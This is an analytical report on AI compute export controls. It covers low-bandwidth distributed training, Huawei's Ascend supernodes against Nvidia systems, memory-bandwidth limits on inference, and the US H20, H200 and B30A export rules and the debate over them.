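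Simulations by Charles and colleagues give similar results. Ordinary training of a model the size of the largest Llama 3 would need links of about 127 Gb/s between sites for the chips to spend half their time computing. Training with 300 inner steps would need 0.7 Gb/s, even without streaming.

### The largest models trained this way

Developers have now used low-communication training well beyond small experiments. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports training a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens across eight groups of chips. The model performed as well as one trained the ordinary way, and its training used about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The method also tolerated frequent hardware failures much better, because the remaining groups can continue when one stops. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter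 model trained with the same method across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, and says that its quality matched that of a model trained in a single data centre.

The largest of these models is probably the 72-billion-parameter one in *Covenant-72B* (2026). Anyone could contribute chips to the run over ordinary internet connections. Earlier internet runs include INTELLECT-1, which trained a 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, and Psyche Consilience, with 40 billion parameters. Covenant-72B's test scores were competitive with those of models from conventional data centres. But those models used different data and training recipes, so the comparison cannot show how much the slow links lowered its scores.

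Pipeline parallelism over slow links has also advanced. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) cites a public training run of a 7.5-billion-parameter model and notes that this kind of training needs less communication relative to computation as models grow.

These runs are still small compared with those of the leading developers. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 6 × 10^23 operations to train, or 2% of the operations needed for the 500-billion-parameter example.

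### How far it could scale

Epoch AI's estimates of the limits to training, by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, are for ordinary training on closely connected chips. Utilisation starts to fall at about 10^28 operations, but the fastest specialised links available in 2024 would raise that threshold to about 10^30. DiLoCo probably does not much change the absolute limit, which is near 10^31 operations, since each group of chips still has to perform its steps in order.

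The number of groups is likely to become a problem much sooner. The 500-billion-parameter example needs 78 groups of 128 H100s, but Charles and colleagues tested no more than eight groups. If their combined formula for model size and number of groups held that far, training with 78 groups would give a loss about 5% higher than training with one. A developer would need nearly three times as much computation to offset that increase. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the penalty shrinks in larger models, but nobody in these studies has tested DiLoCo at close to this scale.

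Memory is another constraint, because each group in DiLoCo has to hold a complete copy of the model. Douillard and colleagues count 12 bytes per parameter for the weights and the inner optimiser's records. The 500-billion-parameter model therefore needs 6,000 GB, which fits in the roughly 10,000 GB of memory on 128 H100s. A group of 16 could hold only about 100 billion parameters. Smaller groups would therefore restrict training even if updates were compressed better, but they would also restrict which models the group could run.

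### Which limits would still bind

A cap on each chip's links, like the 2022 criterion, has almost no effect on communication between groups, because streaming DiLoCo in the example needs only about 0.5 Gb/s (0.06 GB/s) for a whole group. A stricter cap per chip could still slow the work inside each group, where tensor and expert parallelism depend on fast links.

Limiting each group to around 1 Gb/s would stop developers who rely on ordinary training, but it would do little to stop those who can use the newer methods. The basic procedures are public, so a developer's ability to use them depends mainly on engineering skill.

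A limit of 1 Mb/s would seriously hinder training a very large model from scratch. With 4-bit updates every 300 steps, the example run would take more than 500 times as long. If developers achieved 100-fold compression and still exchanged updates every 300 steps, it would take about 20 times as long, or five years instead of 90 days. To restore a 100-fold slowdown, a regulator would have to lower the limit to about 26 KB/s, which is less than the 85 KB/s that Scher and Thiergart estimate for inference. Text compresses well, so a limit that blocks training and allows inference may still be possible, but the range of such limits is much narrower than it first appears.

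The occasional periods of fast communication could become a loophole. A group could perform about 13,000 steps in 48 hours and then exchange a full update in seconds. It is unclear whether training would work with such long gaps, since experiments have mostly used 500 steps or fewer between exchanges. Allowing only incoming data during these periods would probably close the loophole, because groups could not send their updates out.

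Even a well-enforced limit would apply only to chips that have the necessary hardware or sit in data centres open to inspection. It would not affect chips that China makes itself or has already imported. It would also do little to constrain developers who spend most of their computation generating training data with existing models. Scher and Thiergart point out that this work is inference, which the limit is designed to allow, and that a much smaller, well-connected cluster could then do the training.

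## Huawei's large clusters and the price of using slower chips

US interconnect limits don't apply to Huawei's own chips, and the company has built its strategy around fast links. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in a keynote speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), that mainland China would lag in chipmaking processes for a relatively long time. He said Huawei would use the processes available to it and build supernodes, groups of dozens to thousands of chips linked by a network so fast that they work almost as one machine. According to Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (2026), Xu concedes that a single Ascend chip lags behind Nvidia's but is confident that the clusters can compete.

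Ascend chips are slow compared with the chips Nvidia sells outside China, but not by the standards of the export rules. The Ascend 910C peaks at about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a TPP of about 12,500, which is more than five times the H20's.

### The design of the CloudMatrix 384

Huawei launched the hardware in March 2025 as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD and rents it out through its cloud service as the CloudMatrix 384. The best description is in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly by Huawei employees. The system has 48 servers, each with eight Ascend chips and four CPUs. The servers fill 12 racks, and another four racks contain only switches.

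Each server has seven switch chips on its board, each linked to 16 switch chips in the separate racks. The links leaving a server have the same total capacity as the links inside it, so all 384 Ascend chips can send data at full speed at once. This takes 448 switch chips, more than the AI chips they connect. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth is less than 3% lower between servers than within one, and that communicating between servers adds less than a microsecond of delay.

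The CloudMatrix connects all 384 of its chips with the fast links that tensor and expert parallelism need, instead of limiting those links to a single server. This let its engineers run DeepSeek's R1 model across 160 chips, with one expert on each of their 320 dies. Jobs that span several supernodes still rely on a conventional network between them, at 50 GB/s per chip, so they face the usual communication difficulties.

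Copper cables cannot carry such fast signals across 16 racks, so the system uses optical links. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) count 6,912 transceivers (devices that convert electrical signals to light and back), or 18 for each Ascend chip. Nvidia announced a similar optical system with 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production because, according to SemiAnalysis, it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

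### Comparison with Nvidia's GB200 rack

SemiAnalysis compares the CloudMatrix with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which puts 72 chips in one rack. The table uses SemiAnalysis's original estimates, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Power per chip is each system's total power divided by its number of AI chips.

| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
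|---|---|---|---|
| **Per chip** | | | |
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 2,500 | 780 | 0.31 |
| Memory (GB) | 192 | 128 | 0.67 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 8.0 | 3.2 | 0.40 |
| Fast link bandwidth, one way (GB/s) | 900 | 350 | 0.39 |
| Power (kW) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.72 |
| **Per system** | | | |
| AI chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit operations per second (10^15) | 180 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Memory (TB) | 13.8 | 49.2 | 3.6 |
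| Power (kW) | 145 | 559 | 3.9 |
| **Per watt** | | | |
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 1.24 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

Xu gives the same total arithmetic rate for the system. Zuo and colleagues' figures for computing efficiency imply a rate per chip about 4% lower. The power estimates are less certain. The table shows the CloudMatrix using 3.9 times as much power as the Nvidia rack, or 2.3 times as much per operation, but SemiAnalysis now gives 4.1 and 2.5 in its article.

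The comparison that made headlines, between whole systems, is the least informative. The CloudMatrix has a higher total because it contains more chips, and a buyer with access to Nvidia's racks can connect two of them. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank that favours strict chip controls, makes this objection in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) and argues that performance per dollar and the number of chips a company can make matter more. A large supernode makes tensor and expert parallelism easier, but this doesn't make up for a shortage of chips.

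### The Atlas 950 and 960

In September 2025, Xu announced two much larger supernodes:

| | Atlas 900 A3 (CloudMatrix 384) | Atlas 950 | Atlas 960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT | Ascend 960 |
| Maximum number of chips | 384 | 8,192 | 15,488 |
| Racks | 16 | 160 | 220 |
| Floor space (m²) | Not given | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| 8-bit operations per second (10^18) | About 0.6 | 8 | 30 |
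| Date given in 2025 | On sale since March 2025 | Late 2026 | Late 2027 |

The oldest system is the only one that Huawei has clearly delivered in large numbers. Xu reported more than 300 in September 2025, and a year later the company reported more than 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If all of these were full-sized, they would contain at least 384,000 chips, and their combined peak rate would match that of about 120,000 chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks.

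The Atlas 950's status is less clear. Huawei said in September 2026 that the system was in large-scale commercial use. But the one it exhibited in July had 1,024 AI chips, an eighth of the maximum, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* reports that a cluster that opened in Shanghai in September also holds up to 1,024. Huawei Cloud scheduled its rental service for Ascend 950 clusters to start on 30 September in China and 30 November abroad, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

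In early December, Xu said the supernodes built with the 950DT, the version for training, were still in testing. UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026) reports that he expected volume supply around the end of the year. The 950DT was already running models for customers, so the delay seems to affect large training systems more than the chip itself.

Huawei unveiled the Atlas 960 in September 2026 and brought its first chip, the 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. The size of the first systems is unclear. NDTV Profit's *Huawei Steps Up AI Chip Race With 11 New Chips* (2026) says the new optical technology would let a supernode connect up to 4,000 processors, about a quarter of the number in Xu's original plan.

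### Training on Ascend chips

Huawei's own models are the best-documented examples of large-scale training on Ascend chips. Pangu Ultra MoE has 718 billion parameters and uses 39 billion of them for each token, which makes it similar in size to DeepSeek's V3. Huawei reported in 2025 that it trained the model on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% utilisation. Meta achieved 38% to 43% with Llama 3, but that model doesn't use a mixture of experts, which makes high utilisation easier to achieve. If the difference between 30% and 40% were typical, an Ascend cluster would need a third more chips than a comparison of peak rates suggests.

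There is little evidence from outside Huawei. In June 2026, the food-delivery company Meituan said it had trained a model on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*, which does not name the manufacturer. DeepSeek considered training on Huawei chips but has continued to use Nvidia's. Mint's *China's Nvidia alternative?*, citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, but only to run models.

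Software and reliability are probably part of the reason. IFP describes Huawei's software as prone to malfunction and hard to fix, especially in large clusters, and says Chinese developers overwhelmingly train on American chips. Tang and Tran (2026) report in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that experts generally consider Nvidia's H200 better than the Ascend series in software and large-scale networking, though the gap narrows when engineers tune a Chinese system closely. The 950 series also has a new internal architecture, so developers may have to rewrite software they already adapted to the 910C.

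Huawei claims to have fixed much of this. Xu says that new optical components and protocols have made its links 100 times more reliable. Huawei's press release *Showcasing AI-Driven Grid Transformation* (2026) claims that the Atlas 950 raises utilisation 1.6-fold and runs ten times as long between failures. The release does not name the comparison system, so these numbers are hard to interpret. A better test will come in 2027, when Huawei expects many Chinese developers to start training on the 950DT.

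### Running models on Ascend chips

The evidence for inference is much stronger. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on the CloudMatrix and generated 1,943 tokens per second per chip, with each user waiting less than 50 milliseconds per token. DeepSeek's own service averaged 1,850 tokens per second on each H800, a chip with a higher peak rate. The comparison favours Huawei somewhat, since its result comes from a controlled test with prompts of about 4,000 tokens. Serving each user faster also lowers each chip's output, which fell to 538 tokens per second when the engineers reduced the wait to under 15 milliseconds.

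On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released its software for running models on Ascend chips, along with figures from its live service. It compared the 950DT with an unnamed rival, which the industry takes to be Nvidia's B200 or GB200, according to HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*. The Ascend system produced 138 tokens per second for each request, compared with 239 for the rival. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, each Ascend chip earned 118 yuan ($17.60) per hour and each rival chip earned 318 yuan. On this measure, 2.7 Ascend chips replace one rival chip, although the rival is nearly five times as fast in peak 8-bit arithmetic. Generating text depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and the 950DT has half as much as the rival.

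This took a lot of engineering. DeepSeek rewrote its software for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between experts, and spread the experts over 64 chips instead of 32. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that these changes raised output per chip from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second. Without them, a company would need almost three times as many chips for the same output. Other companies can now use DeepSeek's code, so they will not have to repeat all of this work.

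Success in inference does not show that Ascend chips are sufficient for training. UDN's *陸國產算力帶動 德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%* reports Deutsche Bank's estimate that DeepSeek earns a gross margin of about 80% on the Ascend service. But the bank thinks large-scale pre-training still depends on advanced foreign chips.

### What equal output costs

Matching the 16-bit peak of one GB200 rack takes about 231 Ascend 910Cs, or 60% of a CloudMatrix. Scaling SemiAnalysis's original figures to that size gives this account:

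| | One GB200 rack | Equivalent 910Cs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 72 | 231 | 3.2 |
| Stacks of HBM | 576 | 1,848 | 3.2 |
| Power (kW) | 145 | 336 | 2.3 |
| Racks | 1 | About 10 | 10 |
| Optical transceivers in the fast network | 0 | About 3,200 | – |

These figures assume equal utilisation. If the Ascends ran at 30% utilisation and Nvidia's chips at 40%, the buyer would need about 308 Ascends, and the power ratio would rise from 2.3 to 3.1.

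Price is harder to estimate, because few buyers disclose what they pay. IFP calculates that Nvidia's proposed B30A, a halved B300 for the Chinese market, would offer 2.9 times as much performance per dollar of purchase price as the 910C. That figure seems to rely on the B30A's fast 4-bit arithmetic, which the 910C lacks. At 8 bits, the B30A's advantage would be closer to 1.9 times. By either figure, Huawei's customers pay more for chips to get the same performance, and they also have to buy extra switches, transceivers and racks.

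Engineering time doesn't scale with the number of chips in the same way. A company with 100,000 Ascends can spread the cost of new software over all of them, as DeepSeek can, but a company with a few hundred would struggle to pay for it. This probably favours a few large buyers, at least until free software is good enough for the rest.

### Why chips run out before electricity

The extra electricity costs little compared with renting chips. The training run of 3 × 10^25 operations from the earlier example needs about 33 CloudMatrix systems or 55 GB200 racks for 90 days, if both achieve 40% utilisation. The Huawei systems would draw 18.5 megawatts (MW) and the Nvidia racks 8 MW. Tom's Hardware puts electricity at $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions in 2025, so the extra power would cost about $1.3 million over the run. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for H800s, renting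 10,000 chips for the same 90 days would cost about $43 million.

Even at the average Chinese price in 2022, about $91, the difference would be only $2.1 million. So China's low electricity price helps, but having enough electricity matters more. If Huawei's first 1,000 CloudMatrix-type systems were all full-sized, they would need about 560 MW, compared with 240 MW for equivalent GB200s. In a country where data centres wait years for a grid connection, the extra 320 MW could stop a project. SemiAnalysis argues that China does not have this problem, because since about 2011 it has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid.

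Huawei's 910C has the same number of processor dies (two) and HBM stacks (eight) as Nvidia's B200, but does less than a third as much arithmetic. Matching the B200's arithmetic with 910Cs therefore takes more than three times as many dies and HBM stacks, the components Chinese manufacturers have the most trouble obtaining. Even buyers who can pay for the extra electricity are limited by how many chips Huawei can make.

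The shortage was already visible in 2026. Xu said that Huawei could not meet demand even within China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. By December, some companies that had ordered 950DTs within the previous two months would have to wait until the second half of 2027.

### Whether the penalty is growing

Nvidia's newest chip, the R200, makes the comparison much worse for Huawei. The table shows how many Ascend chips match one Nvidia chip, using dense 8-bit rates:

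| Huawei chip | Nvidia chip | Needed to match arithmetic | Needed to match memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C (2025) | B200 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 950DT (2026) | B300 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 950DT (2026) | R200 | 17.5 | 4.8 |
| 960DT (due early 2027) | R200 | 8.8 | 2.0 |

Part of the jump comes from Huawei's side, because the 950DT performs only about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with about 1,500 trillion for the 910C. Huawei instead improved other features, including memory bandwidth and links, which are 2.5 times as fast. The 950DT can also do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, whereas the 910C's 8-bit arithmetic is limited to integers. A developer who needs floating-point numbers for training would have to use the 910C at its 16-bit rate, and would then need 6.4 of these chips to match one B200 working at 8 bits. On that basis, the penalty has still almost tripled.

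Xu similarly said that a full Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's next rack, which holds 72 R200s. The Atlas 950 fills 160 racks, so matching one Nvidia rack would take about 24 Huawei racks and 150 square metres of floor. Matching one GB200 rack took about 10 CloudMatrix racks.

The power penalty has probably grown too. If a 950DT system draws as much power per chip as the CloudMatrix, replacing one R200 takes about 25 kW. The penalty would stay at 2.3 only if Nvidia's R200 system drew 11 kW per chip, more than five times the GB200 system's figure. At 4 kW per chip, twice the GB200 figure, the penalty would be about 6, and the extra electricity would cost around $1.20 per hour for each R200 replaced, compared with 15 cents for each GB200.

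The 960DT should halve the number of chips needed, if it arrives on time and in volume. At 8 bits, the 160,000 950DTs that DeepSeek plans to install have the same combined peak rate as about 9,100 R200s, or 127 Nvidia racks. Bloomberg's sources think Huawei could take more than a year to deliver the 950DTs.

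## Memory bandwidth, inference and the H20 and H200 rules

Total processing performance (TPP) measures only arithmetic, which makes it a poor guide to a chip's value for running models, as DeepSeek's figures for the Ascend 950DT showed. Nvidia's H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but reads its memory faster, so it is slow at training and good at generating text.

US officials have since used memory bandwidth in two controls. The first, in April 2025, stopped sales of the H20 to China. The second, in January 2026, set a limit high enough for Nvidia to apply to sell the much better H200 there.

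### The memory-bandwidth bound

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to multiply by every weight that the model uses, so it reads all of those weights from memory, and then it reads them all again for the next token. This puts a simple upper limit on speed:

steps per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per step

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 GB. The H20 reads 4,000 GB per second, so it can produce at most 57 tokens per second for a single user. The H100 reads 3,350 GB per second and can produce at most 48.

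| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,000 | 3,350 | 4,800 |
| Memory (GB) | 96 | 80 | 141 |
| NVLink, both directions (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Time to read 70 GB of weights (ms) | 17.5 | 20.9 | 14.6 |
| Time for one token's arithmetic (ms) | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Maximum tokens per second, one user | 57 | 48 | 69 |

The arithmetic takes about two operations per parameter, which takes far less time than reading the parameters from memory. An H100 serving one user uses less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, although the H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth.

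In April 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that the H20 was about 20% faster than the H100 at inference. The H20 has 1.19 times the H100's memory bandwidth, so the bandwidth bound implies nearly the same advantage.

### When arithmetic matters again

Operators usually process many requests together, reading the weights once per step and using them for every request, so the arithmetic grows with the number of requests but the weight reads do not. Each request also has its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate values for the text so far. The chip must also read that cache at every step, and requests with different text cannot share it.

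The table gives upper limits for eight chips sharing the 70-billion-parameter model. The limits assume Llama 3 70B's design, 8-bit numbers throughout and no time lost to communication.

| Requests at once | Tokens of text in each | Tokens per second, eight H20s | Tokens per second, eight H100s | H100s relative to H20s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 450 | 380 | 0.84 |
| 32 | 8,000 | 9,100 | 7,700 | 0.84 |
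| 400 | 8,000 | 14,700 | 18,000 | 1.2 |
| 400 | 500 | 16,800 | 104,000 | 6.2 |

The claim that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 holds for small batches but not for large batches of short requests, where the H100's advantage is almost as large as the TPP ratio of 6.7. With long texts, the caches account for most of the data read from memory, and the H100s gain only about 20% from having nearly seven times the arithmetic performance.

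The H20 is also slow at processing prompts, because a chip handles all of a prompt's tokens together, which takes a lot of arithmetic. Eight H20s would need at least half a second to process an 8,000-token prompt, while eight H100s would need less than a tenth of a second. An operator with both chips can process prompts on the H100s and generate text on the H20s.

### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

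When BIS wrote the 2022 and 2023 thresholds, inference mostly meant serving a finished model to customers. IFP argues that inference has since also become central to developing models. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, write long intermediate text before they answer, and they usually answer better when they write more. They therefore generate more tokens from longer texts, which suits the H20.

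Developers also generate text to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on it. But chips run far below their peak rate while generating, so generation can take as much of their time as training.

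For example, eight H100s generating 32 long texts at once take about 0.13 milliseconds per token. Training on each token takes them about the same time, 0.13 milliseconds, with 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation. If the developer added eight H20s to generate the text, the H100s could spend all their time on training and the run would go about twice as fast. The H20s would add only 15% to the cluster's TPP.

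The gain falls to about 40% if the chips generate 400 long texts at once. It also depends on the developer accepting attempts written with slightly outdated weights. Developers rarely publish how they divide their chips between generating text and training, so it is hard to say which case is more typical.

### The H20 and the April 2025 licence requirement

Nvidia began selling the H20 in China in early 2024. By IFP's estimate, the country had about a million of them by April 2025, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered another 1.3 million for more than $16 billion.

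IFP argued that the order was probably illegal under the existing control on supercomputers, regardless of the H20's TPP. To stay below the supercomputer thresholds, the three companies would have had to spread the chips over around 500 data centres, each with fewer than about 2,700 chips. Tencent also appeared to have already trained a large model on H20s. The evidence is circumstantial, but large data centres are more efficient, so it is hard to see why anyone would build 500 small ones.

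IFP also proposed two ways to close the gap in the thresholds. BIS could control any data-centre chip packaged with HBM that would itself need a licence if sold separately, or it could make memory bandwidth a control parameter. The first option would reuse existing BIS definitions, while the second would be easier to adjust.

In April 2025, BIS told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer.

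BIS did not publish the figures. In May 2025 the investment bank Jefferies estimated the memory bandwidth limit at 1,700 to 1,800 GB/s. Reuters reported in August that it was 1,400 GB/s, and that Nvidia had designed a new inference chip for China, the RTX6000D, with 1,398 GB/s. The lower figure is more convincing because Nvidia had also placed earlier compliant chips just below a threshold.

With tensor parallelism, a buyer can combine the memory bandwidth of several chips, although slow links between them reduce the benefit. It would take about three chips with just under 1,400 GB/s each to match the bandwidth of one H20, and about 2.4 to match one H100.

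### The reversal of summer 2025

The requirement effectively banned sales for only about three months. In July 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would grant H20 licences, and in August President Trump announced that the company would give the government 15% of the revenue.

By then Chinese officials had started to discourage purchases. IFP reported in October that Chinese regulators had banned companies from buying either the H20 or the RTX6000D, ostensibly to promote domestic chips. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April. It sold none to China in the next quarter and about $50 million worth in the following one. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's market share in China had fallen from 95% to zero (quoted in CBS News, *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*).

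### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS put this into effect on 15 January 2026. The rule's text in the Federal Register (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China and Macau if a chip meets both of these criteria:

- a TPP of less than 21,000
- a total DRAM bandwidth of less than 6,500 GB/s

DRAM is the ordinary type of working memory, and the total includes HBM and the memory on graphics cards. The rule lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of qualifying chips.

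| Chip | TPP | Share of TPP limit | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of bandwidth limit | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 11% | 4,000 | 62% | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% | Yes |
| MI325X | About 20,920 | 99.6% | 6,000 | 92% | Yes |
| B30A (proposed) | About 30,000 | 143% | 4,000 | 62% | No |
| B200 | 36,000 or more | 171% or more | 8,000 | 123% | No |

BIS evidently set the limits to fit existing chips, more than to reflect a judgement about how much performance is dangerous. The TPP limit is the MI325X's score rounded up to the next thousand, which leaves the chip 0.4% below it. If BIS had wanted to admit only the H200, a TPP limit of 16,000 and a bandwidth limit of 5,000 GB/s would have been enough. Nvidia's next chip up, the B200, exceeds both actual limits by a wide margin. The new bandwidth limit is more than four times the one that Reuters reported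 for April 2025.

The definition of bandwidth excludes two kinds of memory that designers could use instead. The first is memory built into the processor die, where inference chips from a few companies, such as Groq in the United States, keep a model's weights. The second is memory that a chip reaches through its external links, as long as the exporter counts that traffic as interconnect bandwidth, which the rule does not limit. Exporters must still report the interconnect figure, so officials could refuse a chip that exploited this exclusion.

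### Testing, routing and the 50% cap

Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States has to confirm the chips' TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the deal. It can test a sample it selects itself.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States. Shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, so Nvidia has to bring H200s from Taiwan through the United States first. This route lets the US government collect a 25% duty when the chips arrive, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The Chinese government reportedly worries that someone could introduce hidden vulnerabilities on the way, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

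An exporter must also certify that the chips are not for military use, describe how the buyer screens its customers, and list any remote users from China and several other countries. A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.

The rule also limits quantity, which chip thresholds normally do not. Exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the manufacturer has shipped to customers in the United States. The introduction to the rule states this limit in units of the product, while the legal text states it in aggregate TPP. The two measures give the same result for a single model with fixed specifications, but they could differ if an exporter pooled chips with different TPP.

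The cap is half of all US shipments since a product's launch, so Nvidia started with a large allowance for the H200. The allowance will grow slowly because American customers have moved to newer chips. The cap also seems to rule out making chips only for China, as Nvidia did from the A800 to the H20. Such a chip would have no US sales, so its allowance would be zero.

### The B30A

Nvidia had wanted to sell a better chip, the B30A, which would have had one processor die and four HBM stacks, half as many of each as the B300. Its reported price was about $22,500, compared with $53,000 for the B300. At 4 bits it would have had more than 12 times the H20's arithmetic rate, though roughly 7.6 times is a fairer figure for 8-bit work. Its memory bandwidth would have been the same as the H20's.

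The B30A is a simple case of parallel scaling, since two of them match one B300 in arithmetic performance and memory bandwidth. IFP estimated what a training cluster would cost if a developer bought twice as many B30As as B300s. Servers would cost about 1.1 times as much, networking twice as much, and energy 0.8 times as much. IFP weighted these by their shares of a typical cluster's cost and put the total at 1.24 times the price of an equivalent B300 cluster. These figures are rough and rely on reported specifications, but halving a chip's performance and price together would still raise buyers' costs only modestly.

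IFP also estimated how much AI computing power American companies would acquire in 2026 relative to Chinese ones:

| Exports to China | US companies' advantage |
|---|---|
| None, and no smuggling | 31 times |
| None, but smuggling continues | 11 to 12 times |
| B30As, cautious sales | 3.3 to 4.0 times |
| B30As, heavy sales | 1.7 to 2.4 times |
| B30As and other US companies' chips, aggressive sales | 0.9 to 1.6 times |

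The summary of IFP's report compares the B30A scenarios with the first row, which assumes perfect enforcement. The second row is a better baseline because smuggling continues. Even against that baseline, the cautious scenario would cut the American lead by about two-thirds.

The Trump administration never agreed to let Nvidia sell China its Blackwell chips, which include the B300 and the B30A, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The January rule's TPP limit excludes the B30A, although the chip's memory bandwidth is well below the rule's bandwidth limit.

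### Arguments over the H200

Huang argues that Chinese companies will depend on American technology if they can buy the H200 and will turn to Huawei and other domestic suppliers if they cannot. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he repeated this argument to Congress in December 2026, while accepting that national security requires some limits. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, made a similar argument in January, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

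Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, replies that China will build its own chip industry whatever the United States sells it. That will take many years, and he thinks imported chips would help Chinese AI developers in the meantime. IFP adds that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand, so American sales would mostly add to China's supply rather than displace Huawei's products. It also argues that exported chips use manufacturing capacity and HBM that could go into better chips for American customers. The January rule is meant to prevent this by requiring exporters to certify that sales will not delay US orders.

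Members of Congress raised military concerns as soon as the rule appeared. At a hearing, lawmakers and witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States, but warned that more American chips would help it do so (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200*, 2026). A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to require licences for certain chips (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The bill would also write some of the rule's security conditions into law (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act*, 2026).

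The disagreement is partly about whether imports would slow China's chipmakers. Chinese officials seem to think they might, because in December 2025 they considered making companies buy a set proportion of domestic chips with every H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). That supports Huang's view of how imports would affect Huawei, but it also undermines his strategy, because a government worried about dependence can refuse the chips.

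Price made the H200 attractive especially for training. An eight-chip H200 module was to cost about 1.5 million yuan ($214,000), compared with 1.2 million yuan for an H20 module, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. For 25% more money, a buyer would get 6.7 times the arithmetic throughput but only 1.2 times the memory bandwidth. A company that only wanted to generate text in small batches would have gained little by switching. Even so, Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s by the end of 2025, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock.

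### How many H200s reached China

US approvals were much larger than deliveries. From December 2025 to May 2026, BIS approved exports of 879,000 H200s and MI325Xs to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Tencent got approval for 150,000. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Alibaba asked for about 950,000 and got approval for 75,000.

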